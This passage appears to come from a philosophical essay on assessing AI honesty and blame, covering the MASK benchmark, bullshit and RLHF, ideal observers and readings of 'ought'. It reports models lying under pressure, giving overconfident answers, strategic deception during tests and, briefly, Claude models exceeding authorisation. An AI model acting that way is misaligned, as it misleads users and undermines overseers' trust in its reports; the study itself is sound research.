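These definitions require records of many conversations, but not access to the model's internal states. One answer to one forager shows no pattern, so version A might not count as deception even if the model lied. Version B might count if the model's errors usually ran in the direction that users liked, though most people would hesitate to call a sincerely mistaken speaker a deceiver. These definitions also come close to covering the stick insect, which Smith and colleagues use as an example of passive deception. Its body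 reliably gives birds a false belief, but the insect can't stop looking like a twig.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the term to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, traces this indifference to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the second model rates highly. DeVilling argues that raters prefer full, confident answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound as if they know.

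In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asked a model for the current time in Tokyo. The model answered 3:47 PM, although it had no access to a clock, and apologised when the user pointed this out. DeVilling denies that models have beliefs or intentions, which would mean they cannot lie, but holds that an assessor can still criticise an answer that is more confident than the evidence available to the system justifies. On this view, "bullshit" describes what the training process rewarded, so an assessor would look for its source in the developer's training data.

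This gives developers something practical to change, but DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward. Raters notice some errors, and an answer that satisfies a well-informed rater usually has to be correct. Even if the reward didn't depend on truth, training could produce a system that tracks it. A used-car salesman may not care whether what he says is true and still know which car has bad brakes. Indifference to truth therefore doesn't show that a system lacks beliefs, and a system that has them might sometimes lie.

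The idea is more useful for confident answers given by an uncertain model. Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% each and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, as DeVilling notes, but if it always writes "The answer is X", users who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time without any warning. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These answers are not clearly lies, since the model may have thought each one more likely than not, but they are not fully honest either. An assessor who only checked them against the facts would miss the problem whenever the answer was right.

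### The MASK benchmark

Many tests that developers presented as measures of honesty in fact measured knowledge. A model that learns more facts does better on such a test even if it is as willing to lie as before. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues describe, to separate the two. It has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that developers can't train on them. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, for instance whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

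The test compares what a model asserts under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where the truth about a proposition is unwelcome, such as drafting a press statement, and another language model, acting as judge, extracts what the answer asserts about that proposition. In separate conversations, testers ask the direct question neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions whose answers should be consistent with the direct answer. If the neutral answers agree, the testers record them as the model's belief, but if they conflict, the testers record that the model has no belief about the proposition.

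Testers count a model's answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief and as honest if it matches. They record evasive answers separately. They then measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, and in the remainder the models were evasive or had no belief. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier answers had been lies. Its reports matched MASK's classification in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed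 as a lie or as honest.

The best later models do much better. In October 2026, the highest honesty score on the private examples in Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard was about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% when it reasoned before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to one of Anthropic's system cards, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But scores vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Code World Model, a programming model from Meta, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews a replication with seven newer models. Most followed the old pattern of being more accurate but not more honest, while two were far more honest than their computing power would predict.

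Scores from different reports are not always comparable. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), for instance, uses a variant called MASK-Rectified, and the company corrected its result five days after publication.

The headline honesty score can also mislead, because it is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, including evasions and cases in which the testers found no belief. By Scale Labs' count, these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model that knew nothing would have a perfect score. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* therefore adds a normalised score, which covers only cases where the testers could identify what the model knew. If a model lies in 35 of 100 cases and has no identifiable belief in another 30, its honesty score is 65%, but it lied in half of the 70 cases where it had an identifiable belief.

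### Whether MASK measures belief

MASK treats the neutral answer as the model's belief and assumes that the model still holds it under pressure. Smith and colleagues doubt that it always does. They told Google's Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and usually gave up the claim only when they showed it convincing evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak. If the instructions changed what Gemini believed about itself, the claim was false but sincere, and a test that took its belief from a conversation without those instructions would have wrongly recorded a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that offer new evidence about the proposition, but a prompt may change a belief without offering evidence.

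Another weakness of the pressure prompts is that some models may not take them seriously. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such instructions in real use, and the larger, newer ones judged most of the MASK scenarios unconvincing. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. A model that takes a scenario for fiction, or is playing a role, may not intend anyone to believe its answer, in which case Mahon's second condition fails. MASK doesn't check intention for each answer. It is meant to build intention into the scenarios by using ones in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone.

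The mushroom case shows a different gap in MASK, which takes a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. The woman's question was neutral, so a tester who asked it the same way in version A would hear "edible" each time, record that as the model's belief, and mistake the lie for an error. The related questions might reveal a conflict, for example if the model described symptoms of poisoning, but the tester would then record that the model had no belief, which is scored as not lying. MASK can detect a model that abandons its usual answer under pressure, but not one that lies consistently without pressure. Detecting the second kind would take other evidence, such as a reading of the model's internal states.

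In version C, the model answers "edible" about 60% of the time. Three answers in a row would agree by chance in about 28% of trials (0.6³ + 0.4³), so testers who relied only on the direct question would sometimes record a belief the model doesn't have.

### What an assessor loses without beliefs

The woman is equally misled whether the chatbot lied to her or made a mistake. Someone deciding whether she was harmed, or whether the product is fit to advise foragers, therefore has good reason to set the model's beliefs aside. Similarly, defamation law doesn't always require proof that a speaker knew a statement was false. A rule that punished only lies would also give developers little reason to correct a model that made dangerous but honest mistakes.

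But the developer also has to fix the chatbot, and the two faults need different repairs. Better training photographs or a field guide to consult would help in version B. In version A the model already represents the mushroom as poisonous, so teaching it more about mushrooms would not fix the fault. The correlations in MASK support this distinction, since models with more computing power had more knowledge but did not lie less. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a technique that acts on honesty more directly, by adjusting a model's activations while it writes. Its best method raised the MASK honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%, with the largest gains on facts that the model had learned or been given in its prompt. A developer who recorded only that an answer was false could not tell which kind of repair to try.

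Lies and errors also support different predictions. If the chatbot confuses two species, it will probably confuse them for anyone who sends a similar photograph, and a test with enough photographs will give a fair estimate of how often. A lie depends on whatever led the model to tell it, which may be absent from the test. Smith and colleagues similarly distinguish flattery, which developers can measure and reduce without settling what the model intends, from strategic deception, in which a model recognises a test and behaves well until it is over. With such a model, a low rate of falsehoods during testing is weak evidence about what it will do later.

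It is still unclear how well current honesty scores predict behavior elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as the imposter, a role that calls for deceiving the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model. The paper draws no firm conclusion from 12 models, and a model that deceives well in a game is not necessarily inclined to lie outside it.

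Developers already have to decide what MASK scores predict. According to the commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set itself a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK, then released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, with a rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote in the model card that the result did not raise serious concerns because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That defence holds only if a model that contradicts its own beliefs in a press statement won't do the same when it reports whether its code passed the tests, which MASK does not test.

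## What a well-informed observer knows and what the agent could know

People can disagree about an act even when they agree about what the agent believed. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the supplier mislabeled the bottle. One colleague says she ought to have given something else, and another says she did exactly what she ought to have done. They may agree about every fact in the case and still disagree about whether to judge her act by all those facts or only by the ones she could have known.

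That disagreement is easy to confuse with the question of how much a judge has to know before she can reach a verdict. Philosophers have often approached this question by imagining a judge who is better informed than any real person.

### The impartial spectator

Adam Smith described such an observer in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* explains that Smith starts from sympathy, roughly what people now call empathy. A spectator imagines being in another person's situation and notices what she would feel there. If her feeling matches the other person's, she approves; otherwise she disapproves. For example, we disapprove of a diner who screams at a waiter over cold soup because we imagine getting cold soup ourselves and feel only mildly annoyed.

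Real spectators are unreliable because they may not know the facts or may have a stake in the outcome. Smith thought that people want to deserve praise as well as to get it, so they learn to imagine how a bystander without these faults would see their conduct. In a passage that AdamSmithWorks reproduces in *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS*, Smith compares this "impartial and well-informed spectator" to a higher court to which people can appeal when their neighbours have condemned them.

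Smith's spectator is recognisably human, and ordinary people can construct him from long practice in judging others and being judged. Ben-Moshe thinks they do this in two stages, because a spectator formed within one society may share its prejudices. A slaveholder can be scrupulously fair to other slaveholders, but he reaches a standard that could condemn slavery only when he counts the interests of everyone his acts affect.

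### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth asked for much more in a 1952 paper, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. He proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth gave this observer six traits:

- It is omniscient about non-ethical facts.
- It is omnipercipient, which means that it can imagine all those facts vividly, including what other people experience.
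- It is disinterested, with nothing to gain or lose.
- It is dispassionate, so it feels no jealousy or special affection towards any of the people involved.
- It is consistent, and reacts in the same way to the same kind of act.
- It is normal in other respects.

Firth limited the observer's knowledge to non-ethical facts because if the observer already knew which acts were wrong, its reactions could not explain what makes them wrong. He also required the observer to be omnipercipient, because a judge can know that a patient has burns on 30% of his skin without grasping what that is like for the patient.

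Firth conceded that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that we then have no way of telling how the observer would react, and no clear reason to care. That is a serious problem for Firth's theory of what moral words mean, but the observer can still serve as a thought experiment for finding out which facts a verdict depends on, since it removes ignorance as a source of disagreement.

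### Knowing a fact and counting it as relevant

Suppose Firth's observer judges the mushroom case. It knows the value of every activation in the model, so it knows whether the model represented the mushroom as poisonous. But it also knows the colour of the woman's kitchen, which is irrelevant to the verdict. The fact that the observer knows what the model represented is therefore no reason to think its verdict depends on what the model represented.

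Which facts are relevant depends on what the observer is judging. The observer uses facts about the woman to judge the harm, and uses what the model represented to judge whether the chatbot lied.

Human judges also have to decide what to find out, which may differ from what is relevant to the verdict. Sometimes they need fewer facts. If the photograph was too blurred for anyone to identify the species, an assessor may conclude that the chatbot should not have answered "edible", whichever species it took the mushroom for. At other times they need facts that do not themselves affect the verdict. Suppose nobody kept the mushroom and experts disagree about the photograph. To learn about the mushroom, an assessor might then use a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. If the probe indicated that a model with a good record of identifying fungi had represented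 this one as poisonous, that would be some evidence that the mushroom was poisonous.

Appealing to an omniscient observer doesn't settle the disagreement about the nurse either. The observer knows what was in the bottle and that she could not have found out. Whether the observer would conclude that she ought to have given another drug depends on what "ought" means.

### Three readings of "ought"

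In an example adapted from Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Jill, a doctor, can treat her patient John with a cream, a tablet or an injection. The cream would in fact be best for him. Jill believes the tablet would be best, but she has not thought it through, and the evidence available to her favours the injection.

- On the fact-relative reading, what Jill ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not anyone knows them, so she ought to give the cream.
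- On the evidence-relative reading, it depends on the evidence available to her, so she ought to give the injection.
- On the belief-relative reading, it depends on what she actually believes, so she ought to give the tablet.

G. E. Moore, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Peter Graham defended fact-relative views. W. D. Ross also held one at first, but H. A. Prichard persuaded him to adopt the belief-relative view. Zimmerman argues for an evidence-relative view, as does Kiesewetter (2011) in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*.

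Only the belief-relative reading makes the verdict on an AI system depend directly on what the system represented. It is also the hardest reading to accept as a general standard. Kiesewetter points out that a person could apparently escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth for which she has overwhelming evidence. Similarly, a developer could train a medical chatbot so that it never represented side effects. On the belief-relative reading, the chatbot would then do nothing wrong by recommending a dangerous drug.

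One problem with the fact-relative reading is that it can make an act right by luck. In another of Zimmerman's examples, Jill throws a cloth over the drugs, reaches underneath and picks one at random. If she happens to pick the best one, she has done what she ought to do on that reading. Ross thought that an act so unreasonable could not be right, and took this to support his belief-relative view. Zimmerman replies that the argument at most refutes the fact-relative view, not the evidence-relative one.

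### The drug case

Most of this debate centers on an example Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill is a doctor choosing among three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug is safe and will relieve the complaint without quite curing it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose partial relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1000.

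| | If risky drug 1 is the cure | If risky drug 2 is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drug | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Risky drug 1 | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| Risky drug 2 | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected value of a risky drug is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450, so Jill should obviously give the safe drug, which has a value of 80. But on the fact-relative reading, she ought to give whichever risky drug is the cure, because its value is 100. She knows this isn't the safe drug, though she doesn't know which of the risky drugs it is. She can therefore be certain that the only sensible choice is not what she ought to do in the fact-relative sense.

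Graham and Thomson reply by distinguishing what Jill ought to do from what she would deserve blame for, and they agree that she would deserve blame for risking her patient's life. Kiesewetter answers that this distinction doesn't help her decide. Defenders of the fact-relative view had assumed that people could be guided by their best-supported beliefs about what they ought to do, but Jill's best-supported belief is that she ought not to give the safe drug. If she is rational and intends to do what she thinks she ought, she will treat her patient's rash with a drug that has an even chance of killing him.

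Thomson later relaxed her view so that, roughly, only facts some human being could know are relevant. Kiesewetter thinks this doesn't help. If Jill knew that some stranger could tell the two risky drugs apart, but had no way to reach him, she would again have to conclude that she ought not to give the safe drug.

The case also rules out some evidence-relative views. Zimmerman first says, in a formulation he calls extremely rough, that an agent ought to choose the option that is probably best. That would exclude the safe drug, which has no chance of being best. An adequate version has to weigh how good or bad each outcome would be, as expected value does. According to *What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018), Zimmerman's considered view is that an agent ought to maximise "prospective value", which depends on her present evidence.

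Developers can make the same error when they grade an AI adviser. If the grader gives a point for naming the best drug and nothing for any other answer, recommending the safe drug never earns a point, while guessing blindly between the risky ones earns a point half the time. A model trained on such grades would learn to guess rather than recommend the safe drug. With the values in the table, a risky drug has a higher expected value than the safe one only if Jill is more than 98% sure that it is the cure.

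### The miners case

An example from Donald Regan, which Derek Parfit later made well known, does not involve a small prize or a doctor's special duty not to kill patients, either of which the drug case might depend on. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the shaft they are in, all ten drown if the rescuers block the other, and only one drowns if the rescuers block neither, because the water divides between the shafts.

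The rescuers would save five miners on average by blocking a shaft at random, and nine by blocking neither. Given their evidence, they ought to block neither, even though they know that blocking the right shaft would be better because it would save one more life.

The case also raises a problem in logic. It seems true that if the miners are in the left shaft, the rescuers ought to block the left shaft, and that if they are in the right shaft, the rescuers ought to block the right one. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which would be reckless. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane used the example to argue that modus ponens, an elementary rule of inference, can fail. Andrić, in *The Case of the Miners*, denies that the example supports their conclusion. A less drastic explanation is that the "ought" in the premises is fact-relative,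 while the reader takes the "ought" in the conclusion as evidence-relative.

Another mistake is to infer a vague instruction from a specific one. If the miners are in the left shaft, the rescuers fact-relatively ought to block the left shaft. Some philosophers would conclude that the rescuers fact-relatively ought to block a shaft. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects this inference, because rescuers who set out to block a shaft might block the wrong one and drown everybody. People who write incident reports are prone to this mistake. It may be true that the chatbot should have answered "poisonous" to the woman with the mushroom, but it doesn't follow that it should have given a definite answer, because "edible" was a definite answer too.

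### One "ought" or several

Parfit accepted all three senses of the word as legitimate. On this view, the nurse's colleagues need not disagree, as long as each says which sense they mean.

Zimmerman thinks that distinguishing several senses of "ought" would be useless to Jill. He imagines her asking a well-informed friend what to do. The friend tells her that objectively she ought to give one drug, subjectively another and prospectively a third. She can give only one, so she replies, "Which 'ought' ought I to act on?" Kiesewetter agrees that a person who is deciding needs a single "ought", since nobody can rationally intend both to do something and not to do it.

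This is convincing for Jill, but an assessor who reviews the case a month later does not have to choose a drug. Parfit's approach suits the assessor because she can write, without contradiction, that the cream would have been best, that the evidence favoured the injection and that Jill believed the tablet was best. The developer of a medical chatbot is closer to Jill's position, because it has to train the system towards one standard. A system can respond only to information it has or can get, and penalising it for a fact it could not have discovered would only teach it to guess, so the evidence-relative reading is the natural choice.

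### An adviser with a false record

The company that deploys a model and gives it standing instructions is usually called the operator. Suppose a hospital is the operator of a model that advises nurses on antibiotics, and it gives the model patients' records. One patient is allergic to penicillin, but a clerk has entered "no known allergies" in her record. A nurse asks the model what to give the patient, the model recommends penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.

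The table lists verdicts on recommending penicillin in this version and three variations, assuming that the hospital's records are normally reliable.

| What the model received and represented | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| It receives the false record and represents her as not allergic | Wrong | Right | Right |
| It also receives a letter about an earlier reaction to penicillin, but overlooks it | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
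| It receives the letter, represents her as allergic and recommends penicillin anyway | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| It receives only the false record, misreads it as listing an allergy and recommends penicillin anyway | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

An assessor can fill in the fact-relative column with just an allergy test. She needs everything the model received to fill in the evidence-relative column. Only the belief-relative column requires her to find out what the model represented, and it is the only one that shows a problem when the model misreads the record. When Anthropic said the Claude models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable, it was both reporting what the models believed and judging whether the evidence supported it.

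Evidence-relative verdicts still depend on some facts about the model. Kiesewetter takes the available evidence to be the facts that a person would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly, and capacities differ. If the letter is in Hungarian, it is hardly evidence for a model that can't read Hungarian. If it mentions a reaction to amoxicillin, its significance depends on whether the model has learned that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Testers can investigate both abilities by asking the model other questions, without needing to know what it represented when it answered the nurse.

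The readings also apply separately to everyone else involved. If the model had only a false record to go on, it may have done what it ought to have done on the evidence, while the clerk who entered the record did not.

### When somebody knows better

Evidence-relative views have their own difficulty with advice. Suppose a pharmacist who knows about the allergy tells the model that it ought to recommend something else. Her statement seems true. But if "ought" depends on the model's evidence, and its only evidence so far is the false record, her statement seems to be false when she makes it.

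Kiesewetter's solution is to count the evidence available when the agent acts, not when somebody makes the judgment. The model will have the pharmacist's information by the time it answers the nurse, so what the pharmacist told it was true. If the pharmacist is at home and nobody can reach her, the model ought to recommend penicillin, even though she knows better. Zimmerman emphasizes present evidence, which makes it harder to explain why what the pharmacist told the model was true.

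In Kiesewetter's version, an adviser tells Jill which risky drug is the cure. She ought to give the drug he names unless she has good reason to mistrust him, in which case she ought to stay with the safe one. If she mistrusts him without good reason, she still ought to give the drug he names, because she is ignoring evidence that she has.

In the antibiotic case, believing the warning is the safe course. Suppose penicillin is worth 100 to a patient who tolerates it and −1000 to one who is allergic, and another antibiotic is worth 80 to either. The model should then recommend penicillin only if its evidence makes it more than 98% likely that the patient is not allergic. A warning from a nurse who is often mistaken about allergies could therefore still change what the model should recommend.

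An operator may also know the truth and withhold it. On Kiesewetter's view, if a hospital manager knew of the allergy but kept it to himself, his statement that the model ought to recommend penicillin would be literally true. Kiesewetter says it sounds wrong because people who say what someone ought to do normally imply that they are using the best information they could share. The manager's own conduct is easier to judge, because on his evidence he ought to speak up.

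### Objections to full information

Philosophers have used imaginary, better-informed judges to define what is good for a person as well as what is right. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a full-information account of well-being, on which what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she knew what each option was really like. An assessor who scores a user's welfare needs some view of this kind, and the objections to it also apply to Firth's observer.

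One of them concerns reasons to look things up, which a fully informed person would lack. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, gave the name "conditional fallacy" to the mistake of defining something by what would happen under a condition that itself changes that thing. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, explains how the mistake arises here. If an agent had reason to do only what a fully informed version of it would be motivated to do, the hospital's model would have no reason to ask whether the patient had allergies, because its fully informed version would already know.

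Peter Railton and Michael Smith avoid this by treating the informed version of the agent as an adviser instead of an example to copy. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) illustrates the difference with a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and badly wants to hit her opponent with her racquet. A perfectly rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the real player walked over, she would hit her opponent, so a rational adviser would tell her to leave the court and calm down.

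This adviser takes the player's temper as given but would correct a false belief. In an example from Bernard Williams that Tubert also discusses, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink from a glass of petrol, and the adviser, who knows what is in the glass, tells him not to drink it. Such an adviser would make allowances for an AI model that couldn't read Hungarian but would correct the false allergy record. In Jackson's case, she would tell Jill which risky drug to give. The advice model therefore allows for the squash player's weakness but still yields a fact-relative verdict on Jill. Robertson suggests in passing that an ideal adviser might need only the relevant information, and could sometimes recognise the agent's ignorance while sharing it. An adviser who shared Jill's ignorance would recommend the safe drug, and one who shared the AI model's might tell it to ask the nurse.

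Other objections target full information itself. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers people who must choose between very different lives, such as a religious and a secular one. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, sets out two arguments. An adviser who fully understood every option might need emotional capacities that the real person lacks, and the person might then have no reason to care what the adviser wanted for her. To appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity, the adviser would also have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

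Sobel had raised a related problem in 1994. An informed judge might sample the lives one after another, but then her memories of the earlier ones would change how the later ones felt. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she might reach a different verdict after each and have no neutral position from which to choose among them. Murphy (1999) reports that Sobel thought the limits such accounts remove help shape our capacity to value anything.

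Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved the ideal adviser impossible, and adds that her arguments don't apply to accounts that require only as much information as the person could take in. *Against Utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of Sobel's paper, similarly replies that much of the argument fails if the informed judge is allowed to make mistakes. These replies are enough for most outputs an assessor has to judge, since nobody needs to sample two whole lives to see that a woman is better off without mushroom poisoning. The objections have more force when a chatbot advises someone to leave a convent or have a child.

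David Enoch asks why anyone should idealise the judge. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, he argues, giving the judge better information makes sense only if there are independent facts for her to get right. Sobel replies that a person's preferences can determine what is good for her and still need to be informed, because her preference for an option carries little weight if she is wrong about what it would be like. An assessor of an AI incident can accept Enoch's point, since she wants better information about the allergy in order to get an independent fact right.

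### Imagining the system's perspective

Firth's observer has to imagine things vividly as well as know them. Smith distinguished between a spectator who imagines how she would feel in another person's situation and one who tries to imagine being that person, with his character and history. Both kinds of imagining seem to presuppose that there is something it is like to be that person, and nobody knows whether this is true of a language model.

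If the model has no experience, Firth's observer misses nothing by not imagining any, and can still imagine the patient struggling to breathe and the nurse's alarm. Human judges are more likely to imagine too much. Smith remarked that people feel sympathy even for the dead, because they picture themselves alive in the grave. Someone who puts herself in the model's place may likewise imagine a tired doctor at the end of a shift, who could have glanced at the patient's wristband and was afraid of looking foolish if she asked, even though the model had no wristband to look at and may have had no fear.

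A judge can take up the model's perspective in a more modest sense, without asking what it is like to be the model. She can establish what information reached the model, what possibilities that information left open, which of those possibilities its internal states distinguished, and how its answer would have changed if those states had been different. Similarly, an engineer who investigates why a chess program lost may find that it searched six moves ahead and that the checkmate came on the seventh. She can then explain the blunder and say whether the program could have avoided it.

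This functional knowledge is enough for all three readings of "ought", since none of them involves experience. The evidence-relative reading uses the model's information and abilities, and the belief-relative reading needs only beliefs in the functional sense. Gwern's summary cites Anton Tupa, who doubts that knowing what something is like matters much to evaluating it. This seems wrong about the patient, because a judge who had no idea what it is like to fight for breath might well underestimate her reaction. His doubt is more plausible when we judge an adviser's choice by what the adviser knew.

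Smith's theory is harder to adapt to a system without feelings, because a spectator approves of an agent when their feelings match. The spectator could still sympathise with the patient and ask what a careful person with the same record would have recommended. But she could not find the model callous as she might find a doctor callous, which matters if blame is partly a response to how little someone cared.

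If the model is conscious after all, Firth's observer would know it, but human assessors might not. The observer would then consider the model's own interests too, and any distress a task caused the model would count as a harm, even though no one had recorded it. But the patient would still be allergic to penicillin, and the record given to the model would still list no allergies.

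## Judging blame: what the system knew and should have known

In one version of the antibiotic case, the model acted wrongly given its evidence because it overlooked a letter about the patient's earlier reaction to penicillin. Whether it was also at fault depends on why it missed the letter. Similarly, we would judge a doctor who missed the letter more harshly if she had left it unopened on her desk for a week than if a receptionist had filed it under the wrong name.

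Under the epistemic condition, we can blame an agent only if it knew, or should have known, what it was doing. Most of the dispute is about "should have known". That part applies to version B of the mushroom case, because the model took the mushroom for an edible species.

### What an agent has to be aware of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John may have to be aware of four things:

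- what he is doing, which he isn't if he takes the button for a light switch;
- the moral significance of the act, meaning either that it is wrong or that it has the features that make it wrong, such as hurting Mary;
- its consequences;
- the alternatives open to him, such as leaving the button alone.

Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. If someone's arm is broken, some think the person responsible must have foreseen a broken arm, while others think it is enough to have foreseen that somebody might get hurt. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, it did not know about the security company whose scanner ran the code. An assessor who held the stricter view could not blame the model for what happened to that company, but one who held the looser view could if the model foresaw its code running on outsiders' computers.

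This awareness need not amount to knowledge. In an example of Gideon Rosen's, Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, puts it in his wife's tea, and kills her. He believes correctly that the powder is arsenic, but he doesn't know it, because he has no good reason to trust the chemist. He is as much to blame as if he had known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that, partly because of such cases, writers on the subject tend to treat ignorance as the lack of a true belief. An assessor of an AI system can therefore ask what the system believed, in the functional sense, without settling whether its beliefs were well enough founded to count as knowledge.

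A harder question is whether the belief has to be active at the time. A babysitter who has been told about a child's allergy may forget it while she makes lunch. Zimmerman and Rosen require the agent to have the belief consciously in mind, so they would count her as ignorant when she serves the food. Their critics reply that she still seems blameworthy, and that the stricter view would let people avoid blame by not thinking about what they were doing. Language models have similar lapses. A model may correctly state that amoxicillin is a penicillin whenever it is asked, yet fail to use that fact when it reads the patient's letter. The model was ignorant if only active representations count, but if stored ones count too, it had the belief it needed and failed to apply it.

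### Culpable ignorance

In 1983, Holly Smith described culpable ignorance as involving two acts. The first, which she called the benighting act, leaves the agent without a true belief he will need later. The second is the wrong he then does unwittingly. For example, John might have thrown away the gym's operating booklet on his first day and started the treadmill a month later. Most philosophers think such ignorance does not fully excuse the second act, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her later work among the exceptions.

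Ignorance can be avoidable without being culpable. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes Ed, who strays onto private land while walking through the woods. Ed could have checked the property lines at the municipal office. But walkers don't normally have to do that, so if he watched for signs and missed them, he is not to blame for trespassing. Rosen compares this with negligence in tort law, which requires ordinary prudence, not every possible precaution.

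Zimmerman and Rosen used this structure to argue that people are blameworthy much less often than we suppose. Their argument has three steps when applied to John.

1. If John did not know what the button did, he is to blame for pressing it only if he is to blame for not knowing.
2. He can't choose his beliefs at will. He is therefore to blame for not knowing only if he is to blame for something he did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away the booklet.
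3. He is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that this was wrong. If he did not, the first step applies again to that earlier ignorance.

The chain can end in blame only if it reaches an act that John did while believing he should act differently. Philosophers call such an act akratic. People probably act this way less often than they do wrong through carelessness or self-serving beliefs, and an outsider can seldom tell when they have. *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* describes the argument as less ambitious than the old worry that determinism rules out responsibility, since it allows that people can be blameworthy in principle. The paper adds that the argument may be a greater threat to everyday blame.

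Rosen (2003) applied the first step to moral ignorance as well as to ignorance of fact. One of his examples is an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters'. This is unfair to his daughters, but he was brought up to think that this is how things are done, and everyone he takes seriously agrees. Rosen thinks it unreasonable to blame him, because he would have had to invent a new moral outlook to see his mistake.

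### Blame without a knowing fault

Many philosophers think the argument excuses too many people. In *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, Björnsson discusses Vera, who knows that a vase may be standing on the other side of a museum door and thinks she is entitled to risk breaking it. She reasons that if the museum puts fragile things there, that shouldn't be her problem. Vera seems blameworthy because she gives so little weight to the damage. But she sincerely thinks she is doing nothing wrong, so Zimmerman and Rosen can blame her only if she earlier risked reaching the wrong moral conclusion while believing that risk was unjustifiable, which few people have ever done.

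One response is to require less awareness for blame. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate*, examines Rosen's argument about moral ignorance and is among those who think an agent need only be aware of the features that make the act wrong. On this view, Vera is blameworthy because she knows she may break the vase, whatever she thinks she is entitled to do. Claude Opus 4.7 was in a fairly similar position, since it usually took its target for a real company and conceded, when asked, that its authorisation did not cover real companies.

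George Sher went further in *Who Knew?* (2009), where he defended responsibility without awareness. In his best-known example, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. The errand usually takes a few minutes, but this time she is drawn into a long dispute with the school and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She never decided to take a risk with the dog, so her responsibility can't be traced back to a knowing fault. Sher holds her responsible because she fell short of a standard that applied to her, and because her lapse came from the attitudes and dispositions that make her the person she is.

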